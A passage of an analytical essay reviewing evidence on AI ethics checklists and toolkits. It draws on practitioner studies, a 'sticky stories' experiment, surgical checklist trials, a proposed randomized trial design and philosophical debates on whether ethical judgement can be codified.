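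*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* adds a third term, efficacy, for whether a tool can work in ideal experimental conditions. A developer who notices the penalty for career breaks in a laboratory study may not have the time to look for it at work, or the authority to delay a launch because of it.

### What toolmakers have tested

The scoping study covered 37 publications about 27 tools, drawn from a search in late 2022. Most of the evaluations were small and qualitative, such as workshops, interviews, and sessions in which people thought aloud while using a tool. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness. For seven of the tools, the researchers found no evidence that anyone used them. They chose the tools for variety and read only public documents, so these proportions may not hold for all tools, and companies may have run better tests without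 publishing them.

The tests also left out much of what makes ethical work difficult in a company. They usually had one person use the tool alone, although teams build AI systems. In one test, participants played the decision-maker for their team and reviewed an analysis that a colleague had supposedly prepared, so they did not have to persuade a manager, which may be the hardest part of the work. Several tests relied on the same public datasets, including one based on the 1994 US census, and some recruited only students or employees of the toolmaker's company.

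Making a tool easier to use can make it less effective. One group of toolmakers noted that automating an analysis saved time but could leave users understanding less, because they explored less themselves. Many toolmakers also wanted their tools to fit into developers' existing routines. This makes adoption easier, but the tools are needed because those routines don't deal with ethical problems well enough.

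More recent evidence suggests that testing is still uncommon. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools and found that only 36.3% mentioned any check of usability or effectiveness by the tool's creators. Kim and colleagues, who designed the process for outside assessors, rely on this figure when they write that about two-thirds of tools show no evidence of either. The two papers have the same two lead authors.

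The standard was low, because even a hypothetical case study counted and evidence of usability alone was enough. The share of tools with evidence of effectiveness is therefore probably much lower than 36.3%. But Kuehnert and colleagues looked for evidence from before a tool's publication, so a tool that outsiders tested later could still count as untested. The figure measures how often toolmakers publish tests alongside their tools, so it doesn't show that the other two-thirds of the tools fail.

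### What practitioners say about using them

The largest body of evidence on what happens inside companies comes from asking the people who work there. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 surveys and 26 workshops, while only two ran controlled experiments.

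The review doesn't identify the two. A likely candidate from its reference list is Boyd's (2021) study of whether datasheets help engineers spot ethical problems in their data. Boyd gave 23 participants a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it. Eleven also received a datasheet describing the data, and this group mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. This is useful evidence that documentation helps people notice problems, but the exercise was short, and people who notice a problem may not go on to fix it.

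The other studies suggest that more companies now use these tools. Before 2022, many interviewees had never heard of the fairness toolkits that researchers showed them. Since 2023, many have reported using such toolkits to check real products. Some companies have made compliance checklists mandatory, and some practitioners' performance targets include good documentation. Earlier studies found that fairness checklists rarely became part of daily practice, but in a 2024 study, data scientists and product managers edited one to suit their work.

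However, most of these comparisons involve different people in different years, and later studies may have recruited more specialists in responsible AI. One researcher avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners thought people around them had begun to take AI ethics more seriously, but this is evidence about attitudes, not about the effects of tools.

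Adopting a tool can also do harm. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then tried to justify their model with selected metrics. A survey would count these people as users of a fairness tool, but the tool mainly helped them produce a convenient result.

More than 100 of the 161 papers reported that policies and tools were too abstract for development work. One survey of over 1,000 executives found that companies struggled to apply published guidelines, largely because the guidelines were not tied to particular stages of development. Tools also focus on a finished model's outputs and neglect earlier work, such as labelling the data. At the hiring company, a fairness toolkit would become useful only after the team had decided to train the system on past recruiters' decisions,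 which may have been the team's worst mistake.

An even more common complaint, in over 120 papers, was that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described staff shortages, schedules set by product teams, and resistance from managers when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some had time for only superficial bias checks. Start-ups had the most trouble. Studies in regulated fields, including human resources, found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or expertise to do it.

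These counts measure how often researchers heard a complaint, not how many companies have the problem. Interviewers often ask about obstacles, and people who haven't done the work have a reason to blame a lack of resources. Still, so many independent studies are unlikely to be wrong about the general pattern.

Deng and colleagues conclude that effective practice depends less on any single tool than on training, incentives, and clear authority to act on a concern. They also warn about "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator but leave its decisions unchanged. They cite legal research on American personnel departments, which found that courts accepted formal procedures as evidence of diligence even when practices had not changed.

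The review's authors have all published studies of this kind, and most work at Microsoft Research, so they are partly assessing their own field. They recommend field tests and long-term observation inside companies. Observation can explain why a team ignored a checklist, but researchers would still need a comparison group to find out whether the checklist made a difference.

### A checklist designed with practitioners

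One way to address a tool's poor fit with daily work is to have its intended users help design it. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) did this with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. In interviews and workshops, the practitioners described how their teams handled fairness and helped revise a draft checklist.

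They thought a checklist could help mainly by changing who had to raise a problem. Fairness work often depended on individuals who raised concerns on their own initiative and risked annoying colleagues by slowing the project. A checklist that the company requires gives them a legitimate reason to speak. A junior data scientist at the hiring company who suspects that the system penalises career breaks would not have to interrupt a launch meeting, because fairness would already be on the agenda.

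The practitioners also saw that a checklist could backfire if a team under pressure ticked the boxes without discussing anything, or treated a difficult social question as a technical task with a yes/no answer. The company might then believe it had dealt with fairness, which would make it harder for the junior data scientist to raise the subject again. Madaio and colleagues therefore wrote items to start discussions, arranged them by stage of development, and expected teams to adapt them.

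These are plausible accounts of how a checklist might work, from people who know the workplaces well. But the study did not compare teams that used the checklist with teams that did not, and people who volunteer to design a fairness checklist probably care more about fairness than their colleagues do.

### Developers who see no ethical problem

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* examines colleagues who are less interested in responsible AI. The study began with about 22 hours of observation in 2023 at a technology organisation that already had templates, training and a supportive governance team. Even so, one data scientist skipped the fairness section of a template, and another said immediately that a project raised no responsible AI concerns. One team completed its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied.

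The researchers suspected that familiar news stories about race and gender had led these developers to think that ethical problems happened only in other people's projects. They built a system that used the language model GPT-4o to write "sticky stories" about harms the developer's own product could cause. The stories were designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one, software for scheduling lift repairs learns to give low priority to an accessibility lift because few people use it. The lift then breaks down and traps the one disabled employee who depends on it.

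The researchers then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom did not champion responsible AI at work. They advertised it as a general study of model evaluation to avoid attracting only people who already cared about ethics. Each participant completed two fairness tasks from Microsoft's impact assessment template for a project of their own, the first without any stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see either two sticky stories or two ordinary ones, which the same model wrote from a simple prompt.

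| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first task (no stories) | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time on second task | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Ordinary stories added almost nothing to the template. People who saw sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as the other group, and they listed one more harm than in their first task. The paper's introduction gives the difference in time as ten times, which these averages don't support. Everyone did the task without stories first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the change between tasks. The comparison between groups is more reliable because this applies equally to both.

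Participants probably spent some of the extra time reading. They could ask for more stories, and one spent 31 minutes on five of them. The increase in categories is also less impressive than it looks, because participants may have picked up some of the categories from the stories. The researchers used the same published classification of harms to make the stories varied and to count how many categories participants listed.

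Nobody checked whether the harms were likely, either. Severe and surprising stories could direct attention towards dramatic but improbable problems. One participant who worked on code generation called a story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible". Yet this participant had listed no harms in the first task and then recognised that a system could work worse on code not written in English, so even an implausible story can help someone notice a real problem.

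The evidence on later behaviour is much weaker. The researchers emailed 25 participants two months later, and nine replied. The six from the sticky-story group described changes such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection and checking labels more strictly. The three from the other group reported little or no change. Nobody verified the changes, and people who had made one were probably more likely to reply. The experiment is good evidence that better prompts can make reluctant developers think harder for an hour, but it did not measure any effect on their products.

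### What happened with checklists in surgery

Supporters of AI ethics checklists often point to surgery, where researchers have tested a checklist on patients. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the operation, and later counts the instruments and sponges.

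Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced the checklist, with almost 4,000 patients in each period. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements, or staff knowing that researchers were watching, could explain part of these declines.

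The results from Ontario were much less encouraging. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths ran from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a halving like the one in 2009.

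One explanation is that the hospitals implemented the checklist differently. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, and they reported nearly universal use. In an editorial published with the study, the patient safety expert Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not really used it. In the 2009 study, researchers worked with local teams to introduce the checklist and tracked six safety measures. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%.

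Implementation may be only part of the explanation. Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement, and three months may have been too short for teams to change their habits. The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit.

Later research mostly favours the checklist. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, using those still waiting as a comparison. The complication rate was 19.9% without the checklist and 11.5% with it, but the overall difference in deaths was not significant. A 2018 review by Abbott and colleagues combined earlier studies and found about 25% lower odds of death with the checklist. Most of those studies were observational, so the difference may be partly because better-run hospitals were more likely to use it.

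For AI companies, the closest parallel to Ontario's compliance reports is a folder of completed forms. By that measure, the team that filled in its templates afterwards for clients would have counted as fully compliant. The contradictory answers in the conference checklists also show that a completed form is weak evidence of careful use.

### Why AI ethics is harder to count

Researchers studying surgical checklists could measure an outcome that everyone agreed was bad, that usually appeared within weeks, and that hospitals recorded whether or not anyone used the checklist. AI ethics often lacks such an outcome. Wrongful rejections mostly go unrecorded, and experts may disagree about whether a gap in selection rates is a problem. A company may also launch only a few AI systems a year, which gives researchers far fewer cases to compare than the thousands of operations a hospital performs.

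According to the scoping study, researchers on responsible AI have no clearly defined set of measures for changes in the development process or its results. Recorded ethical issues and complaints are easy to count, but the counts can mislead. A checklist can increase the number of issues a team records just by including more questions, and complaints may fall because people have stopped expecting an answer.

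AI researchers could still test whether a checklist leads teams to fix a few serious faults, even without a single measure of ethics as a whole. Surgeons similarly tested whether a checklist improved specific outcomes, namely deaths and complications, rather than medicine in every sense.

### A trial that researchers could run

The scoping study recommends starting with a theory of change, which sets out each step by which a tool is supposed to achieve its goal. For a checklist used by teams that build hiring systems, the steps could be these:

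| Step | What to measure | How the step could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The team discusses the questions before launch | What observers see at a random sample of meetings | One person fills in the form alone |
| The discussion reveals a fault | The share of known faults that the team finds | No question brings the fault to mind |
| The team changes the system | Differences between the system before and after | The deadline is too close, or nobody has the authority |
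| Applicants get fairer treatment | Results when outsiders test the system | The change misses the cause or creates a new fault |

The first stage of the trial could take place outside the teams' normal work. Researchers would give every team the same CV-screening system with planted faults, a method that could also measure an assessment's sensitivity. The system might reject anyone with a career break, misread foreign qualifications, and give rejected applicants no way to challenge a decision. Each team would have two days to examine the system and could change anything or recommend against launching it.

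A random half of the teams would get the checklist. The other half would get the same documents, the same two days, and a general instruction to look for ethical problems. Without that instruction, the checklist might appear to work only because it gave people time to think about ethics. Assessors who did not know which teams had the checklist would then test each system for the faults.

Suppose 50% of teams without a checklist would leave at least one serious fault in place, and the checklist cut this to 25%. A trial would need about 58 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. If the checklist cut the share only to 40%, the trial would need nearly 390 teams in each group. An affordable trial could therefore detect a large benefit but might easily miss a modest one.

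Recruiting participants for the trial would be hard but possible. The sticky-stories study received 291 responses to its screening survey, but researchers had to discard many as fraudulent or low-effort. Recruiters for the new trial should again describe it in neutral terms to avoid attracting only people who already care about ethics, because a checklist that helps them may do nothing for everyone else.

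Success at this stage would establish efficacy. To test effectiveness, a large company or government could introduce the checklist to its departments in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did. Every department would eventually get it, which managers may find easier to accept than leaving some out. Departments still waiting could be compared with those using the checklist over the same months, which matters because AI models and the laws on them change quickly.

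Outside assessors would check the systems for faults on a list agreed in advance, at launch and again six months later. They would have to examine the systems directly rather than rely on the teams' own forms, which might repeat Ontario's problem. Kim and colleagues say a true test of their own assessment process would also need random assignment and follow-up over time, and they expect it to take several years.

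The trial should also check whether the checklist does harm. Researchers could ask each team how confident it was that its system treated applicants fairly. If the checklist made teams more confident but their systems had just as many faults, it would be creating what Kuehnert and colleagues call "a false sense of assurance", and the company would be better off without it.

With enough departments, researchers could also test the claim that organisational support matters more than the tool by randomly assigning some departments a manager with authority to delay a launch, some the checklist, some both, and some neither. If the checklist worked only alongside such a manager, a company that introduced it without giving anyone that authority should expect little improvement.

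## Whether ethical judgement can be written down as a checklist

Some critics argue that the knowledge behind good ethical judgement can't be put into a list of questions or instructions, however well the list is written. A trial could show that a checklist leads teams to fix more faults, but it would not answer this more basic objection.

### Too flexible or too strict

In 2021, Morley and colleagues concluded that almost all existing tools are either too flexible or too strict, which is a practical version of this objection. If a tool is too flexible, a company can interpret its terms in whatever way suits it. A strict tool fixes the interpretation in advance, even though people may disagree about what is right and the best answer may be different in a hospital and a school.

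Suppose the hiring company's checklist has the item "Is the system fair by a definition suited to its purpose?" The company can choose equal error rates, ignore the gap in selection rates, and truthfully answer yes. A stricter item, such as "Is women's selection rate at least 80% of men's?", would remove that choice. But the company might fail it only because its adverts reached few experienced women, and it could pass by forwarding fewer men.

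Almost any system could get a good result from a very flexible tool, so that result is weak evidence that no problem is present or that the outcome is acceptable. A very strict tool is more likely to be wrong about which action is right. Either kind of tool can still show that the team considered the issue.

The dilemma concerns the tools that existed in 2021, so it leaves open whether somebody could write a better tool. Some philosophers go further and argue that no rules, however carefully drafted, could settle every case.

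### Why moral knowledge may not fit into rules

In the influential paper *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that no set of rules can fully capture ethical judgement. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but has to tell when the most important fact is that an action would upset somebody and when it is that somebody else has a right. If people could rank such considerations in advance, a rule could do this instead, but McDowell thinks no ranking would work for every situation. However carefully someone drafted a code of rules, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". He takes this view from Aristotle, who held that the best generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part.

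McDowell argues that moral judgement can be consistent without a rule that anyone could write down. One objection is that anyone who judges consistently must be following some rule, even if they can't state it. McDowell answers with an example from Wittgenstein, in which someone told to keep adding 2 writes the correct numbers up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that they are still doing the same thing. No finite series of correct answers therefore guarantees that a person understands the rule as others do. Even in arithmetic, people rely on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way.

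This reply removes one reason for thinking that moral rules must exist, but it doesn't show that they don't. Arithmetic depends on the same shared understanding, and people can write down its rules. The case against a complete moral code rests mostly on the experience that codes keep turning out to have exceptions, which is good evidence but not a proof. The fact that good judges seldom consult rules adds little to that case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains, people can often just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar is a matter of rules.

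If McDowell is right, a checklist can't establish by itself that an action is right or that an outcome is acceptable, because somebody has to judge whether its rules fit the case. It also can't establish that a system has no ethical problems. But it can record what a team considered and help somebody notice a problem.

### One question with opposite right answers

Moral particularism is the view that morality doesn't depend on general principles. Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher who has done most to develop it, starts from the claim that what is a reason in one context can be no reason at all in another, or a reason on the opposite side, as McKeever and Ridge (2007) put it in *Turning on Default Reasons*. In an interview with Marshall, in *ethics without principles*, Dancy gives the example of a gun found in the butler's cupboard. This is normally a reason to think the butler guilty, but if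 it looks as though somebody planted the gun, it is a reason to think him innocent.

The right answer to a checklist item can also change with the situation. Prégent and Grinbaum's checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes the question "Is the dataset open and publicly available?" If the supplier of the hiring system tests it for bias on 1,000 invented CVs, the answer should be yes, so that outsiders can repeat the test. When the hiring company then runs the same system on real applicants' CVs, the answer should be no, because publishing them would reveal people's addresses and employment histories to anyone, including their current employers.

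The natural response is to add an exception, so that the rule becomes "publish the data unless they contain personal information". But applicants might agree to publication, which would call for an exception to the exception, and they might have agreed only because they feared that refusing would hurt their chances, which would call for another. Dancy thinks this process might go on indefinitely. He also thinks that such additions confuse reasons with the conditions that allow reasons to count, which he calls enablers. The reason to publish the invented CVs is that outsiders can check the test, and the absence of personal information only allows that reason to count.

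However, whether a reason counts for or against an action could vary in a regular way that a sufficiently complicated rule would describe. Dancy told Marshall that McKeever and Ridge had persuaded him of this, and that he had therefore lost one of his favourite arguments. He still considers principles "at best redundant", but he needs another argument for that view. Nobody has shown whether most moral rules have a finite number of exceptions. This may not matter much for checklists, because a complete list of exceptions could easily be too long to use.

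Dancy's point about reasons is most damaging to tools in which "yes" is always the good answer. If a tool's finding that a problem is present rests on one feature, regardless of context, his point would undermine that finding and any recommendation or overall verdict based on it. Adding up points, as Canada's tool does, makes sense only if each answer counts in the same direction in every case. Prégent and Grinbaum's checklist is much less vulnerable because it has no scores and its users are supposed to interpret the questions for each system.

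### Ethics without an answer key

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that it is impossible to build a benchmark for whether an AI system's decisions are ethical. A benchmark needs correct answers to compare the system's answers with, and ethics has no agreed set of them. The paper is not about checklists, but its reasoning would apply to any tool that claims to certify a system as ethical.

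Their main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game in which people choose whom a driverless car should spare, such as its passengers or pedestrians, in an unavoidable accident. Researchers could score a model by how often it agrees with the average response. That would measure whether the model matches what people say they would choose, not whether the choice is right. Philosophers designed many such dilemmas to bring out conflicts between moral theories, which makes them especially unsuitable as test questions with right answers.

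LaCroix and Luccioni also argue, more generally, that anyone who benchmarks ethics assumes moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of what people think. They say that benchmarking also assumes people can know those facts. Many philosophers reject moral realism. Some think that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others think that all moral claims are false.

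If there were no moral facts, four of the five claims that the hiring company's manager might make would be in doubt. The exception is the claim that the team considered the issue, which is about what people did. But an expert panel's conclusions would be just as doubtful, so this gives no reason to prefer discussion to a checklist. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that researchers can't take moral realism for granted, but they don't try to show that it is false. Their criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that an ethics benchmark is impossible.

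Their other argument is meant to hold even if there are moral facts. An AI system in the real world may face an unlimited variety of situations, and no set of examples can include them all. Rare situations will eventually occur if enough people use the system for long enough. AI models have become much better at handling unfamiliar situations since 2022, but a finite test still can't cover every one. This is a good argument against inferring from a good test result that a system has no problem or that its use is acceptable. It doesn't affect a finding that a system has a problem, since a single clearly wrongful decision can be enough to show one.

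LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics", because people then have to say which values they mean and whose they are. The hiring company could test its system for equal error rates and report the result as a measure of something it values, which would be more honest than calling the system ethical. But the rejected applicants may have different values, and the test doesn't determine whose should count.

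### What toolkits leave out of ethics

Drawing on existing reviews of toolkits, Hollanek (2024) argues in *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits* that most toolkits embody a reductionist idea of ethics, which limits how much they can help to change. On this view, ethics can't be a box-ticking exercise for engineers and shouldn't be separated from politics. A toolkit that did separate them might help the hiring company's engineers equalise error rates without ever prompting them to consider whether applicants should have a say in how employers screen them.

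This objection counts mainly against the claim that the outcome is ethically acceptable, because a good result may leave out questions about who has power over whom. It would not make a measured gap between men and women any less real. Hollanek also discusses alternative toolkits, informed by feminist theory and critical design, whose makers recognise these limits. If some toolkits can avoid the reductionist view, the fault is in the content of most toolkits, not the format. Hollanek accordingly suggests ways to use the format "without overselling its transformative potential".

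### What written rules can still do

Rules can set minimum requirements even if they can't settle every case. Dancy's claim about reasons allows some considerations to count the same way in every actual case. For example, a rule could require the hiring company to give every rejected applicant some way to report an error in the data. Breaking this rule would be strong evidence of a problem in nearly any hiring system, though following it would not show that the system was fair. Minimum requirements are therefore much better for identifying problems than for ruling them out.

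Rules can also protect people from their own bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that principles help prevent special pleading, in which people sincerely but wrongly conclude that morality demands less of them than it does. A product manager who adopts a rule months before a launch doesn't yet know which answer will be convenient. Dancy replies that people correct bad judgement by judging better, and that they should look again, as hard as they can, at the reasons in the case. This is good advice, but it probably won't be enough for a manager whose launch is a week away.

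Research in other fields suggests that rules often outperform expert judgement. One of the studies the encyclopedia cites is a meta-analysis of clinical prediction, where researchers can compare a prediction with what later happened. Ethics often has no agreed outcome to compare a judgement with. So although the research is a good reason to distrust confident experts, it is much weaker evidence that any particular ethics checklist would do better.

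Another argument for rules is that people can cooperate more easily if they know which rules others follow. Dancy answers, in a passage quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Ethics without Principles*, that we can "rely on people by and large to do what is right". That is plausible among friends, but a job applicant doesn't know the people who run the hiring system and usually sees only a rejection. A published rule gives the applicant something to hold the company to, although each exception or appeal to judgement in the rule makes the company's behaviour harder to predict.

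Lists also help people remember what to consider, even people with excellent moral judgement. This is consistent with McDowell's view, since he accepts that it can take effort to see a situation correctly and that a skilful description can help somebody to do so. A question about career breaks could help the hiring team in this way without determining its conclusion.

Morley and colleagues answer the charge of futility by pointing to medical and research ethics, which combine laws, policies and procedures with discussion of particular cases. A research ethics committee, for instance, may apply written rules about consent and then debate whether a study's risks are justified. Written procedures and judgement can therefore work together, though it is less clear that they would do so as well in AI companies. Doctors have a professional duty to their patients, while the developers of a hiring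 system work for a supplier or an employer, and the applicants are not their clients. A research ethics committee can also often block a study, but many AI ethics boards can only advise.

### A checklist for teaching people to notice problems

Prégent and Grinbaum, who work at the French research centre CEA-Saclay, use their checklist for a much more modest purpose. Their training framework, published in October 2026, has four steps:

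1. Participants use the checklist to identify ethical issues in a system and select the most serious and complex ones.
2. They relate each issue to one or more of ALTAI's seven requirements, such as privacy or human oversight.
3. They choose measures to address the issues, usually no more than eight, from a long list called the Portfolio of Measures. They can also write their own.
4. They look for tensions between the requirements and justify their trade-offs.

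A session lasts three hours. After half an hour of theory, groups of up to seven people spend 90 minutes on an exercise, and all the groups then compare and challenge their conclusions. In one exercise, a self-driving taxi collecting a patient from a hospital blocks an ambulance for two minutes. On another trip, the taxi drives off with a passenger's medication locked in its boot, and the company records the suitcase as a lost item. Participants have to decide which measures would address both failures and which only one. They can choose at most eight, so they have to set priorities, because many would otherwise choose dozens.

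Prégent and Grinbaum respond to two common criticisms of checklists, that ethical judgement depends on context and that people who tick every box will believe they have met the requirements. They agree that their checklist can't determine which issues matter in a given case. It is meant to help people who don't know where to begin, and they deliberately left it incomplete. The judgement is supposed to come from the discussion, in which facilitators ask participants to give reasons and to say what would change their minds. Participants may also conclude that nobody should use the system, if they can explain why the available measures would not be enough.

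This is a good answer for a training session, because nobody certifies a system at the end. It is weaker for a company that uses a similar list a week before launch, with no facilitator and no time for debate. The designers' version of the checklist also omits the opening questions about who will use the system and whom it will affect, because the exercises already supply a context. A team working on a real product would need to ask those questions.

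Prégent and Grinbaum tested the framework in eleven pilots with 432 participants, of whom 250 were engineering students in a single pilot. They used the pilots to improve the materials, for example by making the second step explicit because participants struggled to get from issues to measures. But they collected only informal feedback and did not measure what participants learned, so the pilots don't show that the training improves participants' judgement or the systems they build.

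In the pilots, participants with a legal background quickly focused on privacy and discrimination, while many AI researchers and engineers began with technical robustness and safety. Some groups agreed after comparing their reasons, but others did not. Prégent and Grinbaum consider this normal and advise facilitators not to force a consensus. In a real assessment, however, the result could depend heavily on who was in the room, which is awkward for anyone who wants to rely on judgement instead of rules. A checklist would at least make each group consider the same subjects.

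### Ethics as a Service

Morley and colleagues try to resolve the dilemma they describe by requiring a company to follow the same steps and justify its decisions publicly each time, while allowing it to reach different answers for different systems. They call the proposal "Ethics as a Service", after a form of cloud computing in which a provider runs the underlying machines and customers build their own software on them.

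An independent, multidisciplinary board would take the provider's role. It would draw up an ethical code in discussion with the people the company's systems affect, offer a range of tools that had proved effective, and set out the procedure, which would have to include a way to shut down a system that breached the code. It would also regularly audit the company's conduct as a whole, not just its finished products. The company's developers would work out what the principles mean for a particular system, choose from the tools, and publish a record of who made each decision, when and why.

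The division makes sense because developers know the system, while outsiders have less reason to excuse its faults. Leaving everything to outsiders could also make employees feel that ethics was no longer their job. But the developers would still interpret the principles, and could do so in whatever way was convenient. The published reasons would make this easier to challenge, if someone outside the company had the time and knowledge to read them.

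Morley and colleagues raise several of the most serious objections themselves. If the company pays the board's members, they may have a conflict of interest. If the board that wrote the procedure also audits the results, it may want its own work to look successful. Audits cost money, which could be a particular burden for small companies, so Morley and colleagues suggest adjusting oversight to the risk. They also leave open who should decide to stop developing a harmful system. This may be the most important gap, because a board that can't stop development has to rely on the company's goodwill when the company has the most to lose.

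The proposal also depends on proven tools, which are scarce. Digital Catapult was running a partial pilot with its AI Ethics Framework in 2021, but Morley and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether the proposal would work.

### What remains in dispute

Morley and colleagues, Prégent and Grinbaum, and the critics of checklists could all agree that a completed checklist doesn't prove a system ethical, but still disagree about whether written rules make people's judgement better or worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David McNaughton called moral principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance", partly because people using them are tempted to force a complicated situation into familiar categories. Defenders of principles expect the benefits to outweigh this drawback.

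Researchers could test part of this disagreement by giving teams a hiring system with planted faults, only some of which the checklist covers. If teams with the checklist found more of the covered faults than teams without it, and just as many of the others, the worry about distortion would look exaggerated. If they found fewer of the others, the checklist would be narrowing their attention, and its makers would have to weigh that loss against the gain.

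No experiment of this kind could settle how good a system has to be. Morley and colleagues write that one algorithm can be fairer than another, but that it makes no sense to call an algorithm fair in absolute terms, just as one object can be faster than another but not fast in absolute terms. But a car can still be too fast for a street outside a school, and the hiring company likewise has to decide whether its system is fair enough to use.

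People may also disagree about this even after discussing it carefully and agreeing on the facts. A manager might think the system is acceptable because it makes fewer mistakes than the recruiters did. An applicant might reply that they could at least have asked a recruiter for an explanation. Somebody then needs the authority to decide, and the company can't settle who that should be by adding another question to the checklist.
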